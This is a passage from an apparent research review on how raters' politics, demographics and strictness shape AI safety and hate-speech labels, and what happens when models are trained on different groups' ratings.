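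*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) made the missing comparison on a different task. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent rated each of 3,750 YouTube comments on television news about LGBTQ+ people as positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. The raters were judging attitude, though a negative rating is close to a harm label. Three models then did the same task.

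| Model | Matches with Democrats | Matches with independents | Matches with Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 52.6% | 49.5% |

All three models matched Republicans least, but only by three or four points less than they matched Democrats. Republicans also agreed less with the other two groups (kappas of 0.41 and 0.40) than Democrats and independents did with each other (0.48). Republicans may have read the comments differently, or their answers may have been less consistent. Each comment had only one Republican rating, which makes it hard to tell these explanations apart.

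The pattern is less clear for demographic categories. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with individual raters in four sets of toxicity, offensiveness and politeness labels. Raters' gender, race and education changed the chance that a model matched their label by about 5% at most, and the group that models matched better varied by dataset. Disagreement among the raters affected that chance far more. The study did not include political beliefs, so it doesn't contradict the finding about Republicans. Together, the two results roughly fit van Dijk's account.

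### Strictness and targets in newer models

For more recent models, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, separated a general threshold from a response to particular targets. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1, the ten questions from Measuring Hate Speech. Their statistical model describes how readily a rater chooses an answer over the next less hateful one:

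log-odds = θ − δ − τ − αⱼ − βⱼₘ

Here θ is how hateful the comment is according to human raters, δ is how hard the question is to endorse, and τ is the parameter for the step between the two answers. Rater j has a general threshold, αⱼ, and makes an extra adjustment, βⱼₘ, when a comment targets group m, so the gap between raters can change with the target.

All nine models flagged hatefulness more readily than the median human rater. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher thresholds, meaning they flagged less readily (a correlation of 0.52). Thresholds also varied with the target of the comment, and 82 of the 126 adjustments for target were statistically significant. Every model had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims than its general strictness would predict, but most had a higher one for comments about gay people.

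A simple left-wing lean would not easily explain that combination, because it should lower the threshold for both groups. The results show that the models' ratings depart from an average human scale, but not which political group's ratings they are closest to, because Sachdeva and Boudol did not compare the models with human raters of different politics.

### Political leaning on a questionnaire and in labels

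Many studies have found that language models give left-leaning answers to political questions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that this lean follows from the goals developers train for, because principles such as avoiding harm correlate with left-leaning values. If so, a developer could produce a left-leaning model even with a politically balanced group of raters. But this is an argument about principles, and a model's answers to a questionnaire may not predict how it labels harm.

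Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested the connection with eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models. Most leaned left and libertarian on the Political Compass, a 62-question test, although the wording and language of the prompt affected their positions. The researchers then told the models to adopt political personas. One model moved from −2.7 to +6.9 on an economic scale from −10 to 10 when it played a free-market supporter.

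The same kind of instruction changed hate speech labels only modestly. The target group made a larger difference to how well the models identified hate speech. On average, they ranked a random hateful post above a random harmless one 69% of the time for LGBTQ+ targets and 57% of the time for women. Guessing would give 50%.

Personas mattered more when the posts attacked political groups. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) used 688 Reddit posts labelled in an earlier dataset as hateful towards groups such as liberals, communists and conservatives. The table shows how often models with left-wing or right-wing personas labelled the posts hateful.

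| Model | Attacks on Democrats: left persona | Attacks on Democrats: right persona | Attacks on Republicans: left persona | Attacks on Republicans: right persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 42% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50% | 44% | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65% | 49% | 56% | 68% |

With the smallest model, left personas flagged more posts than right personas whichever party was attacked, so they had a lower threshold for flagging. With the two larger models, the side that flagged more changed with the party attacked, as Critical Discourse Analysis predicts for human readers.

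The reversal is poor evidence about real raters because these partisans were simulated, and a model may have learned what people believe partisans do. Real partisans exaggerated each other's bias in Solomon and colleagues' experiment, and a language model trained on what partisans write could do the same. The reversal is better evidence that one sentence in a prompt can change which political attacks a model flags.

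### What changes when models replace raters

Replacing people with a language model removes much of the disagreement that a team could see by comparing several people's labels. The labels still depend on the choice of model and the instructions, but one model's answer doesn't show whether another model or prompt would have produced a different one.

The choice of model alone can change how much hate speech a dataset appears to contain. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label the same 500 tweets, 43% of which were hateful according to the original dataset. Mistral labelled 75% as hate speech, Qwen 71% and Zephyr 43%. Zephyr matched the original figure only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the others. None of the four prompts Kotte tried fixed the problem for all three models.

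The instructions given to models also affect their labels. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports on models that labelled anti-immigrant comments on German political TikTok videos. Splitting one broad question into two lowered the share of comments labelled anti-immigrant by 7 to 10 percentage points for every party, which resembles a change in threshold. But with both versions, the models found more anti-immigrant comments for the centre-right CDU/CSU than for the far-right AfD, a ranking that did not appear in the crowd workers' labels.

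The order of the questions can affect the models' answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose answers indicating more hate. These were the four least capable models, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

A developer could instead adjust a model to match a particular rater. Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, tried a method for this on tweets labelled left, centre or right. Before the adjustment, one of their models, Qwen, called nearly everything left. The method leaves the model itself unchanged and learns to calculate two numbers, s and g, from its internal representation of each tweet. It then changes the scores for the three answers:

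- left: subtract s + g/2
- centre: add μg
- right: add μs and subtract g/2

A positive s moves the answer from left towards right, and g moves it from either end towards the centre. The learned constant μ, between 0 and 1, limits how much the method adds back. After training on 20% of the labels, accuracy rose from 45% to 66% for Qwen and from 47% to 67% for Llama.

These labels described the politics of a tweet, not its harmfulness, and the "annotator" that the models learned to match was the dataset's single official label for each tweet. The experiment shows that a small correction can move a model towards a chosen set of political judgements, but it does not show that the correction can reproduce one person's judgements about harm. To try that, a developer would have to decide whose judgements the model should match and get harm labels from that person.

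## Chatbot conversations and prompts rated for safety

Most AI safety datasets contain only a few labels per text and don't show who gave them, so developers can rarely fit a model to one person's judgements of harm. Two datasets are exceptions. For *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of chatbot replies from up to 123 people per conversation. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts (messages a user might send to a chatbot).

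| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raters judged | A chatbot's last reply | A chatbot's last reply | A user's prompt |
| Number of texts | 350 | 990 | 150 |
| Raters | 123 in the US | 173 in the US and India | 100 in the US |
| Ratings per text | 123 | About 73 | 100 |
| Form of the answer | Yes, no or unsure to 16 questions | Yes, no or unsure to 24 questions | A score from 0 to 100 |
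| Rater's politics recorded | No | No | Yes |

With this many ratings, researchers can compare groups of raters on a single text, which isn't feasible with three or five. But unlike in social media posts, the harm may be bad medical advice or help with a crime, so CDA's predictions about targets and implicit discrimination apply to only some of the material. In DICES-350, about 22% of the conversations were on racial topics, 14% on politics and 10% on gender.

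### What the DICES raters judged

Aroyo and colleagues, most of them at Google, took the conversations from a collection of 8,000 between people and LaMDA, a Google chatbot from 2022. The people were told to provoke the chatbot into an unsafe answer within five turns. Raters answered questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, taking sides in politics, and breaches of company policy such as promoting a brand. Many of the chatbot's replies were innocuous. In one, quoted in *SimBench* (2025), it asks whether the user is all right and ends with "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though."

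Raters reported their gender, ethnicity, age group and education, but were not asked about their political beliefs. The question about politics concerned the chatbot's reply. Aroyo and colleagues describe demographic categories as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. This is close to van Dijk's view, but without data on raters' beliefs, DICES cannot show whether beliefs predict labels better than demographic categories do.

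The researchers reduced each person's answers to one overall judgement. A single "yes" to any question made the reply unsafe, and otherwise a single "unsure" made it unsure. This rule magnifies small differences in strictness. Suppose one rater answers "yes" to each of the 16 questions with a probability of 2% and another with a probability of 4%, independently each time. The chances that they call a reply unsafe are

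1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

1 − 0.96¹⁶ ≈ 48%

A two-point difference on each question has become a 20-point difference overall. It also doesn't matter why a rater objected, so two people who both call a reply unsafe may have objected to different things.

Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Just over 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

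Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the majority of the raters on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened in only 4%. The experts were mostly just stricter, which resembles a threshold difference. They also write the guidelines that other raters follow, so a dataset based on their labels would make their strictness the standard. Strictness is probably not the whole explanation, because *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Homan, Serapio-García and Taylor, 2023) links the disagreements to the structure and content of the dialogues and to the reasons for the ratings.

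### Race, gender and their combinations

In one conversation, the user proposes to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answers, "Great! I will be here when you return!" Of 104 raters, 61 found the reply unsafe, including 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black raters more sensitive to the subject.

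CDA would predict this for a text that alludes to violence against Black people. The chatbot's words are friendly, and a reader has to know the history to see what is wrong with them. But the researchers chose the example to illustrate their point, and with 23 Black and 25 White raters, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 2% of conversations, or seven of the 350.

Homan and colleagues therefore analysed both DICES datasets together, using mixed-effects models on about 101,000 overall judgements by 252 raters. Ethnicity alone had no clear effect for the main groups. For men of average age and education who rated one batch of conversations, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating was below 12.5% in each of six ethnic groups. Men and women probably differed, but the estimated probability that the difference was large was only 38%.

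Combinations of ethnicity and gender had clearer effects. South Asian women were more likely than White men or White women to report a problem, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to choose "unsafe". CDA allows for such combinations but did not predict these two, as was the case with age and politics in Measuring Hate Speech.

The result for South Asian women may partly reflect where they lived. More than half of the raters of the larger dataset were in India, but the models did not include the rater's country. Raters in India, whatever their ethnicity, may have had different experience with chatbots or understood an American joke differently. Age also had a strong effect, but Homan and colleagues describe its direction inconsistently. They write in one passage that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, and in another that younger raters were more likely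 to choose "unsafe".

The researchers also tested whether raters' ethnicity was more strongly related to their ratings when experts had judged a conversation more harmful. For Indigenous raters, the estimated chance of an "unsafe" rating rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones. For White raters, it rose by 11 percentage points. This is a statistical difference in how the groups read the conversations, but it does not show that Indigenous raters responded to attacks on their own group, because the analysis used the degree of harm and not the target.

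Homan and colleagues report that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education had 3.12 times White raters' odds of finding content unsafe. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are also compatible with somewhat lower odds than White raters'. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so two or three unusually sensitive people could have produced much of the effect.

Group information explained little more of the variation in ratings once the model accounted for individual raters and conversations. Those two alone accounted for 58.8% of the variation. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the batch of data raised this to 60.4%, and adding combinations of these factors did not change it. The combinations did slightly improve other measures of how well the model should predict new ratings. Group membership can still help to explain why some raters are stricter.

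As in Hart's experiment on metaphors, filtering may have removed some people with sincere but unusual views. Homan and colleagues looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, worked too fast, or repeated one answer, though they inspected the answers before removing anyone.

### Inferring the rules a rater applies

A label shows what a rater decided but not what the rater objected to. Asking for reasons takes time, and people don't always know why they made a decision. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead tried to infer each rater's rules from the labels alone.

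They started with a list of concepts that might matter for safety, such as "false factual claims presented as true" or the chatbot "changing the subject". A language model recorded which concepts were present in each conversation. For each rater, a program then searched for a short set of rules that reproduced that person's labels, in this form:

unsafe if (concept A and concept B) or (concept C and concept D), otherwise safe

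Comparing two raters' rules shows which combinations of concepts only one rater seems to object to. The researchers first tested the method on language models, and the rules predicted the models' labels with 71% to 83% accuracy. They also told GPT-4o to label texts as two imaginary raters, one who considered weapons harmless and one who considered drugs harmless, and the method correctly identified the difference.

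Oesterling and colleagues applied it to DICES-350 and found both rater mistakes and different standards for what counts as unsafe. Some raters called a reply unsafe when only the user had been offensive, although the task was to judge the chatbot. The researchers treat this as a misunderstanding of the instructions. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful statement, or when it asked a friendly question that invited the user to continue. The safety experts had labelled the researchers' examples of all three patterns "safe", but the instructions did not make clear whether changing the subject was enough.

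The researchers illustrate the patterns with examples but don't estimate how much disagreement each one explains. Their data seem to include the 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, since they count 43,050 annotations, or 123 for each conversation. Some of the slips may come from those raters.

It is also not always clear what counts as a slip. Xu and colleagues define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions, and acknowledge that in practice errors are hard to separate from genuine differences. In the lynching conversation, the reply "I will be here when you return" is disturbing because of what the user has just proposed, so a rater who judged those words alone would find nothing wrong. A rater who seems to be labelling the user's message by mistake may believe that a chatbot shares responsibility for a conversation it cheerfully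 continues.

Oesterling and colleagues also inferred rules for groups of raters from each group's majority label. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responded kindly and later asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Most millennials considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters with a college education, unlike those with less education, objected when the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. The groups applied different standards to the chatbot, but the researchers say they don't know why and make no causal claim about identity.

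A more basic difficulty for CDA is that the method gives every rater the same description of the text. The researchers wanted the concepts to record facts and leave interpretation to the raters. Whether the chatbot mentions a weapon is a fact, but whether it is "kind and empathetic" or the text contains "manipulative or coordinated misinformation" is an interpretation, made here by a language model. If the model didn't label the housing comment contemptuous, the rules could not show that the refugees' son had found contempt in it, and they might attribute his label to another concept that was present.

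Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding these rules to a model of the majority's judgments, so that it flags whatever any group finds harmful. This protects groups whose objections a majority vote would override, but it gives no weight to a group that finds a text harmless when others object. On social media, this approach could preserve the excessive flagging of African American English and reclaimed slurs.

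### A hundred people and 150 prompts

To get prompts that people would disagree about, Li and colleagues started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. For a question about firearms, for example, the least harmful version asked about the legal steps for buying one, and the most harmful asked for help with smuggling. From the resulting 62,612 prompts, a search program selected 150 that covered many subjects and mostly fell near the middle of that range.

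The 100 raters, recruited through the online platform Prolific, imagined that a chatbot had given a helpful and accurate answer to each prompt. They scored its potential harm from 0 to 100. The example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example for 100 was a request for help with trafficking children. Raters used their own values to choose scores between these points. Their average scores rose with the intended level of harm (a rank correlation of 0.59), and they disagreed more about prompts of moderate or fairly high harm than about harmless ones.

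One prompt that raters disagreed on was a question about which objects academic papers most often document in self-harm incidents. A student writing a literature review and a person in danger could use the same words, so a rater has to imagine who is asking. Van Dijk's theory of context implies that raters who imagine different people will judge the prompt differently. But differences in strictness could also explain why people disagreed most in the middle of the scale, as they could for the hate ratings collected by Salminen and colleagues.

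Before the rating task, participants answered questionnaires on their general values, moral concerns, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. They had also reported their politics, religion, education and other details, including how much toxicity they had experienced online. These data make PluriHarms a better test of the role of beliefs than DICES, although none of the questionnaires covered the specific subjects of the prompts.

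### What the shares of variance mean

Li and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much of the variation in the 15,000 scores different kinds of information could explain.

| Information in the regression | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompts | 27.3% |

The prompt features included the intended level of harm, the kind of harmful act or effect, and the values at stake. Variance is based on squared distances from the average, so these shares exaggerate the contrast. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The typical shift in a score that each kind of information explains is then

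traits: √0.023 × 30 ≈ 4.6 points

prompt features: √0.273 × 30 ≈ 15.7 points

The prompt's effect is between three and four times as large as that of the traits, not 12 times.

A trait is also the same for all 150 prompts a person rated, so it can help explain why their scores are high on average, but not why they scored one prompt higher than another. Li and colleagues similarly say that the design limits what traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts. If lasting differences in strictness accounted for 10% of all the variation, traits that explained 2.3% of all the variation would explain almost a quarter of those differences.

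A small shift in scores can change labels if it always goes in the same direction. Suppose a prompt has an average score of 50, people's scores for it have a standard deviation of 25, and a developer counts scores above 50 as "harmful". About 57% of raters will call the prompt harmful if their traits raise their scores by 4.6 points, and about 43% will if their traits lower their scores by as much. A majority of three raters would choose "harmful" about 61% of the time in the first case and 39% in the second. The same shift would hardly ever change the label of the question about the weather.

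The 2.3% is less certain to be systematic in this sense than the researchers suggest. Their regression on traits accounted for differences between prompts but not for each rater's general strictness, which the first analysis of POPQUORN also left out. The 15,000 scores come from only 100 people. If scores by the same person correlate at 0.1, the formula used for POPQUORN implies that the standard errors for traits should be about four times as large.

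With only 100 raters, some of the explained variance could also be due to chance. Thirteen traits unrelated to the ratings would on average account for 13/99, or about 13%, of the variance between 100 raters' average scores. If differences between raters make up 10% of the total variance, chance would account for about 1.3 of the 2.3 percentage points. The risk is greater for combinations of traits, because 13 traits form 78 pairs. The selection method kept only 24 predictors, but it chose them because they fitted these 100 raters. Predicting new raters' scores would show how much of the 6.9% is not due to chance.

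Noise is only part of the unexplained variance. A more detailed but less interpretable description of the prompts, taken from inside a language model, raised the prompts' share to 39.1%. Some of the rest will come from differences in strictness that the questionnaires did not capture, and some from people reading the same prompt differently. Because each person scored each prompt only once, nobody can separate differences in reading from passing moods and careless clicks.

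### Lower harm scores from liberals

In PluriHarms, more liberal raters gave lower harm scores on average, as did men and more educated people. In the study by Sap and colleagues, by contrast, conservatives rated anti-Black posts more leniently.

The researchers' coding implies that the men in the sample were more liberal than the women, but they say the opposite. The mistake is probably in that remark and not a reversed scale, because the political scale shows the expected link between conservatism and religiosity, and the gender scale fits their statement that the women were older. The direction of the political effect therefore seems right, although its statistical significance has the weakness already described.

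CDA does not require people on the left to notice more harm, so the effect, if real, contradicts only a simple reading of the theory. CDA traces judgements to beliefs about the subject of a text, and many of these prompts concerned crime, sex, security or self-harm, not contempt for minorities. Conservatives may see a question about illegal drugs as a step towards breaking the law, while liberals may see it as a request for information that adults are entitled to. In Sap and colleagues' study, conservatives also found swearing more offensive than liberals did.

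But that explanation came after the result, and CDA could have explained the opposite result just as easily. The two studies also differ in their questions and material. Raters deciding whether a post is racist judge what someone wrote, while raters scoring a prompt judge what might happen if a chatbot answered it. A fair test would first measure people's views on drugs, crime and access to information, then have them rate both kinds of text.

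PluriHarms tests only roughly whether beliefs predict labels better than demographic categories do. The researchers merged 21 psychological measures into three broad factors, which they call weakly interpretable. One factor, for instance, contrasts authority and power with concern for everyone's welfare. Education and gender still predicted scores when the regression included these factors, which at face value counts against the prediction. But factors this broad may miss the beliefs that predict labels, just as a left-right scale does. Ethnicity, income, religion and sexual orientation did not predict scores on their own.

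Experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media were the traits most strongly associated with higher scores. Both may affect what a reader recognises, though neither is an ideology. Experience does not always go with higher scores, however. In the original analysis of CTDP, cited by Homan and colleagues, people who often saw others being targeted were less likely to rate comments as toxic.

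### Traits that matter for some prompts

Li and colleagues also tested whether a trait mattered more for certain kinds of prompt. Such interactions are closer to what CDA predicts than a general tendency to give high or low scores is.

| Rater's trait | Content of the prompt | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Values authority and power over universal welfare | Sexual content | 0.036 |
| More liberal | Harm to children | 0.032 |
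| White | Criminal activities | 0.032 |
| Heterosexual | Discrimination or bias | −0.022 |
| Considers religion important | Sexual content | 0.020 |

A positive figure means that scores rose more steeply among people with the trait than among others as that kind of content increased. Liberals gave lower scores than conservatives overall, but the gap narrowed, or possibly reversed, as prompts involved more harm to children. A constant difference in strictness between the two groups cannot produce this pattern.

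The result for sexual orientation is the most relevant to the prediction about targets. Content involving discrimination raised the scores given by non-heterosexual raters more than those given by heterosexual raters. This fits the idea that people who are more often targets of discrimination notice it more readily. But the category covers discrimination of every kind, so a prompt about bias against older workers counts as much as one about bias against gay people.

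All of these effects are tiny. The researchers measured scores, traits and content in standard deviations. If a standard deviation of the scores is 30 points, a coefficient of 0.032 means that a rater who is one standard deviation more liberal adds about one extra point when a prompt is one standard deviation higher in harm to children. The selection method also picked out the strongest of more than 800 possible pairs of traits and prompt features before the researchers calculated p-values, so some of the 21 interactions they list could easily be accidents of this sample.

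People gave more weight to immediate physical dangers and crimes than to psychological or social harm. With the other features held constant, prompts involving psychological harm received slightly lower scores. If raters use the same priorities elsewhere, they may give a low harm score to language that demeans a group without threatening anyone, even when they notice that it is demeaning.

### Fitting a model to one person

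Li and colleagues then tested how well AI systems could predict each person's scores. They gave a system that person's scores for 100 prompts and asked it to predict the scores for the other 50. For comparison, they gave it the average scores of all the raters. The table shows the average error on the 100-point scale.

| System and method | Fitted to the individual | Fitted to the average |
|---|---|---|
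| GPT-4.1, shown examples with scores | 19.3 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, given a written summary of values | 23.3 | 26.0 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 31.1 | 36.1 |

GPT-4.1 was wrong by 26.3 points on average when it had no scores to learn from. Giving it the average opinion of 100 people reduced this error by less than a point, while giving it a person's own scores reduced it by seven. People evidently differed in lasting ways that an average label doesn't capture, and this result doesn't depend on the doubtful significance tests for traits.

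As in *Beyond Demographics*, part of the gain must come from how strictly people rate and how they use the scale. The researchers could have measured that part by moving the average-based predictions up or down to match each person's typical score.

Another comparison suggests that people differ in more than strictness. When the systems had only 10 or 20 of a person's scores, they made better predictions if those scores were for prompts similar to the one being predicted than if the prompts were picked at random. If people differed only in strictness, any prompts would work about equally well. Similar prompts did not consistently help when the systems learned from average scores, so the advantage seems to come from how particular people judge particular subjects. This advantage disappeared once the systems had 50 scores.

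This is some of the better evidence in PluriHarms that people read prompts differently, and aren't just more or less strict. It doesn't show that those readings are ideological. A person whose relative was defrauded may score every prompt about scams highly, whatever their politics. GPT-4.1 inferred the written summaries of people's values from the same scores that it used as examples in the other method, so the summaries don't independently test the role of values. They did worse than the examples, so either they missed some of the person's values or the scores depended on more than values.

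## Models trained on the ratings of different groups

GPT-4.1 predicted a person's harm scores better from that person's own ratings than from the average of everyone's. But developers usually pool ratings to train one model, so disagreement matters to them only if different raters would have produced a different model. The most direct test is to train copies of the same model on different groups' ratings and compare the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany.

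### Women, men and 1,761 replies

The participants rated a small open model's replies to prompts about gender, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The model had no safety filtering. It answered either with no instruction or with an instruction to reply as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality. Each participant saw five randomly chosen pairs of prompt and reply out of 1,761, and about three people rated each pair. They rated how much they agreed, on a five-point scale, that the reply was toxic, stereotyped, sensitive, emotionally aware and helpful.

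| Odds ratio | Toxic | Stereotyped | Sensitive | Emotionally aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men compared with women | 0.82* | 0.79* | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.28* | 1.27* |
| Black compared with White participants | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.58* | 1.44* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Ali and colleagues write in their abstract that men rated the replies "18% less toxic" than women did, which sounds like an 18% lower score. The figure comes from the odds ratio of 0.82, and the researchers had first reduced the five-point scale to disagree, neutral and agree. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a reply is toxic, her odds are 1. A comparable man's odds are 0.82, which is a chance of

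0.82 / (1 + 0.82) ≈ 45%

The difference is five percentage points, and it shrinks to three if the woman's chance is 20%. The abstract also mistakenly gives 27.9% as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness. In the paper's tables, that figure is for sensitivity, and the figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.

Many of the replies demeaned women, so CDA would predict that women found them more toxic than men did. But every prompt concerned gender, so nobody can tell whether the women reacted to the demeaning content or were stricter in general. Munzert and colleagues found that women rated posts as more hateful whether or not the posts attacked women.

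Political leaning had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity or stereotyping. That counts against a simple version of the theory, but averaging across the five instructions may have hidden an effect. If liberals objected more to the replies written for a believer in patriarchy, and conservatives objected more to those focused on equality, the two tendencies would cancel out. Ali and colleagues did not test whether the gap between groups depended on the reply, though their data would allow it. They also didn't ask about attitudes to gender roles.

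Agreement within each group was low. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. If women shared a reading that men did not, women should agree with one another more than a mixed group does. The researchers don't report alpha for mixed groups, but values this low make it hard to claim that women, or conservatives, share a reading of these replies.

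### From ratings to a model's behaviour

Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on the ratings of one group at a time. They compared women with men for toxicity. For emotional awareness, they compared liberals with conservatives and White with Black participants. Both groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings.

They used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot directly from pairs of replies and needs no separate reward model. Each pair consists of a better-rated and a worse-rated reply, and training minimises

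−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ measures how much more likely the better reply has become since training began, s⁻ measures the same for the worse reply, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

GPT-4o mini rated the toxicity of the trained models' replies from 0 to 1 and judged whether each reply was emotionally aware. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The share of emotionally aware replies was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant.

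A difference in strictness can't easily explain these results, because DPO uses only which of two replies was rated better. Suppose women give two replies toxicity ratings of 4 and 2, and men give them 3 and 1. The men are more lenient, but both groups consider the second reply less toxic, so their ratings produce the same training pair. Strictness would matter mainly at the ends of the scale, where a lenient group may give both replies the lowest rating and produce no pair. If the differences between the models are real, they suggest the groups ranked some replies differently, which would be a reading difference.

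These differences may not be real, however. Each participant rated only five random replies, so the two groups in a comparison also differed in which replies they happened to see. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, few enough that a handful of unusual raters could have influenced the result. The pattern held across the seven models, but all seven learned from the same ratings, so their agreement doesn't show that the pattern would hold with other raters. Orlikowski and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by shuffling raters between groups. Here, training models on random halves of the participants would have shown how much two models differ when their raters are divided by chance.

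Another problem is that GPT-4o mini's scores may not reflect what each group sees as emotionally aware. Black participants and conservatives gave the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings got lower scores for it from GPT-4o mini. A model trained on a group's ratings could therefore suit that group better and still get a lower score. In Pofcher and colleagues' study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, GPT-4o mini matched Democrats' labels slightly more often than Republicans'. Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against two experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but they did not ask members of each group to rate the trained models.

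### Whose ratings, and what happens to them

The researchers also varied how they processed the ratings, this time using everyone's.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of another training method, GRPO | 0.139 |

In this table, the option named first always produced the less toxic model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has a model write several replies to a prompt and favours those that earn an above-average reward. The researchers compared GRPO with DPO when training for low toxicity and emotional awareness together. For toxicity, the training method mattered about four times as much as the raters' gender, while the rating scale mattered only slightly more than gender. For emotional awareness, DPO's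 advantage over GRPO was 5.5 percentage points, barely more than the difference between liberals' and conservatives' ratings.

Keeping disagreement reduced toxicity by 0.242 and majority voting reduced it by 0.158, which is the basis for the abstract's claim of "roughly 53% greater toxicity reduction than majority voting". The 53% isn't comparable to the 18% for men and women, which compares odds. Two other ways of combining the ratings help to explain the 53%.

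| Labels used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating, rounded | 0.229 |
| The majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Majority voting did little better than taking one person's answer. Three people using a five-point scale can give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" label was sometimes one person's answer. Averaging, which also produces one label per reply, did almost as well as keeping every rating. But an average doesn't show who disagreed, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3.

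The success of averaging suggests that majority voting did worse because it discarded information about degree. We would expect averaging to do better even if people disagreed only through carelessness, because it partly cancels random errors. So the experiment doesn't show that training on minority views improves models. A lack of training data is a simpler explanation for the poor result with unanimous ratings, since people gave identical ratings to only about 15% of the replies.

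Two other projects varied the raters more directly. Pofcher and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama 3 on labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents. All three groups had labelled the same comments, which avoids one of the problems in Ali and colleagues' design. The versions' classifications of new comments differed considerably. But only one rater from each group labelled each comment, so two versions trained on labels from different Democrats might also have differed.

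Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, chose raters using the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. They started with the raters in PRISM, a dataset in which people in 75 countries scored their own conversations with chatbots. They drew a panel of 145 raters whose ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age roughly matched those of American adults. They then trained three Llama models on the panel's preferences and, for comparison, on those of the full pool.

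Sana and colleagues compared the models using 75 principles produced by a separate, representative American panel. Models trained on the smaller panel consistently ranked above those trained on the full pool, and the advantage grew with model size. This supports the prediction that labels depend on the mix of raters, as they did in the invented pools that labelled posts about migrants and council tenants. It is weaker evidence about ideology, because the quotas covered religious affiliation but not politics or attitudes to particular issues. The researchers also gave every panel member equal weight, regardless of how many comparisons each had supplied. If the full pool's most active raters counted for more, part of the gain may come from removing that imbalance.

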